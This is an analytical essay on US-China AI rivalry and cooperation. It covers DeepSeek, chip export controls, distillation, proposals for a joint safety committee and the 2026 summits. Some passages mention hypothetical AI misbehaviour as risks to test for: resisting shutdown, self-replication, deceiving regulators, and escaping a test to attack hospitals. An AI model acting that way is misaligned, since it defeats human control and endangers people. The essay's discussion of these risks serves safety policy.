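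DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model R1 was built on, took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That famously low figure leaves out the earlier experiments, the staff and the purchase of the chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers, but those servers also did other work, so the true cost of R1 lies somewhere between the two numbers.

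Wong refused to call R1 a Chinese victory or an American loss, and said it vindicated cooperation between the two countries. CSIS supplies good evidence that R1 was neither a Chinese victory nor an American loss. American researchers reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, and American companies began adapting its techniques, so both countries gained from the same discovery.

It is less clear that cooperation deserves the credit. The two governments had not agreed to anything, and DeepSeek's technical team had trained almost entirely in China. Published research and Nvidia's chips crossed the Pacific without any joint project. R1 therefore supports Wong's view that scientists should be free to publish and read each other's work, but it offers little evidence about whether governments can agree on safety.

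Brian Wong also told those who objected to DeepSeek's censorship that they could run the model on their own machines. This avoids the filters on DeepSeek's service, but Audrye Wong and Fedasiuk say the parameters still reflect the political content of the training data. A developer can change that by retraining the model, which takes more skill than downloading it.

The column does not mention another drawback of openness, which is that each open-weight release gives better material to people who want to build dangerous agents, and nobody can recall it. In 2026 Wong urged Washington and Beijing to track such agents built by criminals, fanatics and rogue states. He thinks restricting access is impossible, and he is surely right about models already released, but it doesn't follow that a laboratory should release its next, more capable model.

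### The case against the chip controls

Wong set out most of the case against export controls in the May 2025 column on the hubris of the two great powers. Wong argues that the controls leak because advanced chips reach China through Southeast Asian countries. The column mistakenly describes this as evading the Chips and Science Act, a 2022 law that mainly subsidises chipmaking in the United States. The controls are Commerce Department rules, and the most recent ones are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The mistake doesn't affect Wong's argument about leakage.

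Wong also doubts that companies and scientists will do what governments want. Nvidia was reportedly designing chips for China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned of a "tremendous loss" if American firms missed a market that would soon be worth $50 billion. Chinese scientists were leaving the United States as American officials grew more suspicious of them. Allies might stop cooperating too. The United States makes only about 10% of the world's semiconductors, so it needs Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to enforce the same restrictions. Wong thinks Trump's erratic behaviour has strained their loyalty.

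In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip if the US government received 25% of the sales. Babic and Wong replied that critics of the decision were ignoring two benefits of trade: cheaper electronics for American households and the leverage Washington gains when the world depends on American technology.

The first benefit is hard to see, since H200s go into data centres rather than household goods. The second is real but may not last. China's dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might stop selling, and Beijing has prepared for that. In February 2025, according to CSIS, the founder of Huawei told Xi that a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies was aiming for 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Xi called for self-reliance in AI that April. The controls probably sped this effort up, but renewed sales would not necessarily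 end it.

### What DeepSeek's chips show

Many people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. High-Flyer's A100s don't show this, because the company bought them before the first controls took effect in October 2022, as Wong's column acknowledges. But DeepSeek says it trained V3 on a different chip, the H800, whose history is more embarrassing for Washington.

The 2022 rules blocked a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a compliant chip. They did not know that Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses in the A100 to slow its connections to just below the limit, left its processing power intact, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer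 H100, needed only a minor redesign. CSIS says officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not ban the two chips until October 2023.

This is better evidence for Wong's view of companies than anything in Wong's columns. It also shows how a badly drafted rule failed, but not that a better one would. SemiAnalysis claimed that DeepSeek also had at least 10,000 H100s, which no Chinese company could legally buy. If so, chips got past the stricter rules too.

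CSIS wants to keep the controls, though it expects them to slow China at best. It says they can work only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and if Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC fail to produce a real alternative to Nvidia. It considers both conditions exceedingly difficult to meet.

Many people reply that shortages make Chinese engineers more inventive. CSET's *DeepSeek shows why U.S., China can still collaborate on tech* quotes two China specialists, Hannas and Chang, who say this, and many of DeepSeek's improvements do suit chips with slow connections. But American companies can use the same improvements on more chips. CSIS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms multiply AI performance by 3 each year, while growth in computing resources multiplies it by 4.6. In an extreme case, a Chinese laboratory would match every improvement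 in algorithms but add no chips. After two years, its American rival would have about 21 times as much computing power (4.6 × 4.6). The Chinese laboratory could make this up with better algorithms only if it kept them secret, but Wong admires DeepSeek for its openness.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a stronger case against relying on chip controls alone. Smuggling is profitable and apparently growing, and efficient algorithms achieve the same results with less hardware. A country can also benefit greatly by spreading good, cheap models through its economy, even if it never has the best one. Chatham House therefore recommends several layers of control, including checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud. It adds that these controls need the support of allies, and that allies find it hard to plan around a policy that keeps changing.

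### Chips and models in late 2026

The policy changed again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Chinese companies had been able to rent time abroad on advanced Nvidia chips they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the department also began to require new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on.

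Four of those five countries are in Southeast Asia, so the department evidently agrees with Wong about where the leaks are, but it drew the opposite conclusion, that it should extend the controls. The new rule also moves towards Chatham House's recommendation by covering the use of chips as well as their ownership.

A day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. This was less than a year after Babic and Wong had defended the H200 decision. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of the chips there in the third quarter. Huang had resigned the week before Nvidia's announcement, in a scandal involving an executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore under US investigation over chips diverted to China.

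The gap between the two countries' models has not widened under the controls. CSIS judged DeepSeek's early 2025 models to be about as good as the best American models of mid-2024, which put them roughly half a year behind. In late 2026 the best Chinese models still trail by some months, although American companies also have stronger unreleased models. Nobody can say how large the gap would be if China had been able to buy every chip it wanted. But a lead of some months is far short of the two years Amodei hoped for, and a six-month pause for safety work could use up all of it.

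Chinese companies may also be catching up through distillation, which chip controls do not address. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. It also weakens Babic and Wong's premise that the owner of a model can exclude others, because a developer who can't get the model itself may still be able to train another one on its answers.

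Copying probably doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's success. CSIS warned American policymakers against dismissing it as theft and propaganda, because the company had made real technical breakthroughs of its own. Distillation should also help a company stay close behind its rivals more than overtake them, since once its model matches theirs, it has little left to copy.

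## What Washington and Beijing could do together, and what they have agreed

Chip controls may slow Chinese laboratories, but they don't make Chinese or American models safer. Wong wants the two governments to work together on safety, and has proposed ways to do so in three columns since 2023. Washington and Beijing have since agreed on a few things that resemble his ideas, though many other people had made similar proposals.

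### Wong's proposals from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Wong called for a standing committee on AI safety, made up of academics, people from AI companies and officials from both governments. It would meet often, with in-person meetings held on neutral ground. Members would share what they knew about how AI systems behave, look for rules that both countries could accept, and agree on limits to training data and methods so that neither country's models learned to be hostile to the other.

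Limits on training data would require the most disclosure. A developer would have to show an inspector its training text, which is a commercial secret, and the inspector would still struggle to tell whether the company had used that text. Testing the finished models for hostility would be simpler. Wong's 2026 proposals rely on tests of behaviour and leave out limits on training data.

In the 2023 column, Wong also asked both countries to keep some research open to foreign funding. He separated "technical research", such as the design of chips and advanced AI, from "management research" on law and regulation. He proposed that universities write fairly lenient guidelines for joint management research, and they would presumably have to disclose who was paying for it. He also wanted the two governments to renew their 1979 agreement on science and technology, which was then on a six-month extension.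 They renewed it in December 2024, but only for basic research.

Wong's distinction works when a lawyer compares two statutes, but less well in safety testing, because someone who wants to know whether a rule is adequate may first have to find out how to make a model misbehave. Universities could avoid part of this problem by limiting joint experiments to models that anyone can already download.

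In *Hong Kong Can Serve as a Critical Site for Sino-American AI Engagement*, Wong (2024) wrote that the United States and China should leave some subjects out of their engagement on AI, namely semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, algorithms for military strategy and tactics, and the use of AI in intelligence work. Wong thought the two countries could still agree that human commanders, not AI, should direct battles.

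By June 2026 Wong had proposed a more specific role for the committee. It would be a track 1.5 body, which mixes officials with academics and other private experts, and it would maintain a list of warning signs and tests for dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans. Scientists would get protected channels for telling each other about alarming behaviour, especially in models whose parameters are secret. Wong also proposed that the two governments jointly track and disable dangerous agents released by criminals or fanatics, and that universities have more freedom to work together on existential risk.

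### What a shared test gives away

Suppose the committee devised a test of whether a model can break into a power station's control system. An American company that reported a high score would reveal to Beijing that the United States had such a tool. Because the test would need realistic targets, a weaker laboratory would also learn from it what to train for.

The committee could reduce this problem by sharing test methods but not results. Each government would test its own companies' models and tell the other only which safeguards it required. The committee could also begin with tests for loss of control, such as whether a model resists being switched off. Knowing how to run these tests is of little use to an army, because armies don't want weapons that resist being switched off.

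Because Wong is especially concerned about closed models, most of the burden would still fall on American companies. American engineers can download many of the best Chinese models and test them without asking permission, but Chinese engineers can't do the same with the best American ones. Washington might therefore feel it was giving more than it got, while Beijing could reasonably answer that its companies had already made their disclosures.

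Joint action against criminals raises a similar difficulty. To warn Beijing about a dangerous agent, an American agency might have to reveal how it found the agent and which American systems were vulnerable. The governments also disagree about who counts as malicious, and Beijing might include people who use AI to get round censorship. They could avoid some of these problems by cooperating only against attacks on targets such as hospitals and power grids.

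They already cooperate in this way against drugs. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two countries' agencies had recently solved several cases together and caught dozens of suspects. But unlike fentanyl, AI that is good at hacking is something both governments want for themselves.

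### Promises that are hard to check

Wong says little about how either government would know whether the other was complying with an agreement. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but they can't tell from those images whether an army has authorized a model to fire. An army can also change a weapon's software overnight. Even an inspector who found an officer in charge could not easily tell whether that officer had thought about the model's recommendation before approving it.

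Many proposals for verifying limits on AI training rely on tracking chips, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Wong leaves semiconductors out, which makes talks easier to start but removes one of the more promising ways to check whether the two countries are keeping their commitments.

Imperfect checks would still help. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country had to be 75% sure of its partner, because a partner who broke the agreement left it with nothing. If the country has a probability d of noticing the breach in time to catch a rabbit instead, the trust it needs falls to (3 − 3d)/(4 − 3d). With a 50% chance of noticing, it needs to be only 60% sure, and with an 80% chance, only 37.5% sure.

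Some promises need little checking because each government has its own reasons to keep them. A government that let a machine launch its nuclear weapons, for example, would endanger itself as well as its enemy.

### Talks as a way to win something else

Either government could also use safety talks to extract concessions on other matters. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same with AI talks.

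Some Chinese commentators also distrust Washington's motives for holding talks. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States would build its own practices and values into AI guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead. By contrast, in July Asia Times (2026) described a view among Chinese commentators and in state media that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing, and would tighten its controls regardless.

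Excluding chips from safety talks, as Wong suggests, would stop negotiators from offering restraint in exchange for chips. But the same people have been handling both subjects. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng also discussed AI when they met for trade talks in New York on 20 September. A separate committee like Wong's would make such exchanges harder, but it would also have less power to commit either government to anything.

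### Hong Kong as a meeting place

In the 2024 column, Wong suggested Hong Kong as a venue for talks between officials and for a second set among academics, entrepreneurs and lawyers. The city's laws on data, media and business are more international than the mainland's, and its universities had just held two large conferences on AI. Wong also wanted Hong Kong to persuade OpenAI and other American companies to open research offices there in return for access to the market of the Greater Bay Area, the group of cities that includes Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The companies could then compare their practices with those of mainland firms.

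Wong acknowledged that OpenAI did not let people in Hong Kong use ChatGPT. A bigger obstacle is that the city has lost much of its autonomy since Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. A month after Wong's column, Hong Kong passed a second security law, under which state secrets can include scientific and technological information. A researcher who learned of a serious flaw in a Chinese model would have to wonder whether it was legal to tell an American colleague. Washington has treated Hong Kong like the mainland for export controls since 2020, which would complicate any joint venture.

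Wong, who works at a Hong Kong university, replied that such worries did not make the city unfit for these conversations. That is plausible for a conference on AI law, where the papers are public, but much less so for the confidential warnings that Wong now wants scientists to exchange. Hong Kong is also hardly the neutral territory called for in the 2023 column. The governments have not lacked places to meet, since their officials have discussed AI in Geneva, New York, Washington, Beijing and Shenzhen, which is just across the border from Hong Kong.

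### Which subjects are negotiable?

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company reports, mostly from 2023 or later. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy each concerned. Two authors then rated how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their own disagreements by discussion.

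| Agreement | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

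Wong proposes that the two countries share tests, one of the subjects on which they moderately agree. Both wanted developers to test models before release, but American tests focused more on whether models would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Chinese tests on whether they would produce forbidden content. One Chinese evaluation put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. A Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped them. The Chinese documents also contained less than the American ones about models that copy themselves or evade human control, though tests for that kind of behaviour would probably be the safest to share.

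There was only weak agreement on disclosure, which all of Wong's proposals need to some extent. The strong agreement was on subjects that require little of a government, such as consulting experts, which almost any government can say it will do.

The American half of the comparison is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that talks would not necessarily be most valuable on the subjects where two countries agree.

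They recommend that governments discuss security-related tests and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors, while standards bodies handle ordinary product safety. This resembles Wong's first two proposals of 2026, except that Wong would give the tests to a mixed committee. Officials may find it easier to share secrets with each other, but independent scientists have already begun this work. In a statement from a meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western researchers named red lines that included AI systems replicating themselves and deceiving regulators.

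### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

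In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later. The agreement had no means of verification and set no limits on using AI to detect an attack, although a false alarm from the AI could mislead the human making the decision.

### The summits of 2026

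Trump and Xi have met three times this year. Before the first meeting, in Beijing in May, *Testing the Waters* (Wong, 2026) predicted narrow, short-term deals. Wong expected China to invest in and buy from the United States, with a bilateral board of trade to vet the investments, and Trump to relax the chip controls considerably. Wong also thought deals were likely on energy, including Iran's hold over the Strait of Hormuz, and on exchanging rare earths for lower tariffs. Wong saw too little trust for a breakthrough on Taiwan and did not list AI safety among the likely deals.

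The prediction was mostly right. The leaders created a Board of Trade in May and by September had agreed on lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction. But the large relaxation of chip controls did not happen, and AI mattered more than Wong had expected. Before the meeting, Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) noted that officials wanted a communication channel for AI. Afterward, Wong called the summit "vibes-driven" but thought Trump's talk of guardrails could lead to more substantial work between ministries.

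That work produced its first written result in September, when Xi visited Washington. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed both but still called the technology AI. It added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

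Neither government explained what the channel was for. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. By 17 November, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

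These details will determine whether the channel is useful. If an American model escaped from a test and began attacking Chinese hospitals, an alert in the first hour could help the hospitals and show Beijing that it was an accident. But the company would know first, and Washington can pass on only what the company tells it. Someone in Beijing also has to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

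Bessent set out what he expected from the dialogue on 10 November: the two sides would compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them. This is the closest the governments have come to Wong's shared indicators. The same report, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

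Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, even though Washington had extended its chip controls three days earlier. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

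The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the state news agency's report, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The report does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Bessent's announcement is therefore weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the Lima statement, though the rule he announced covers far more than nuclear weapons. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the rule would work nine days after the meeting.

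The rule is roughly what Wong hoped for in 2024, since it concerns who decides and doesn't require either army to reveal its algorithms. But it would not stop the commander in Wong's earlier example from using an untested language model to choose targets, because a human would be involved. Depending on what "major" means, the rule might not cover a single drone either.

The published agreements omit much of what Wong proposed. They do not give independent scientists a role in the dialogue, provide for freer academic exchange or cover training data. In an interview quoted in Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent promised in May that the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but the September lists do not include it. Neither Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Chinese news agency's mentions a formal session of the AI dialogue,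 although both governments had said one would take place by the end of November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the tariff cuts they left unfinished in Shenzhen.
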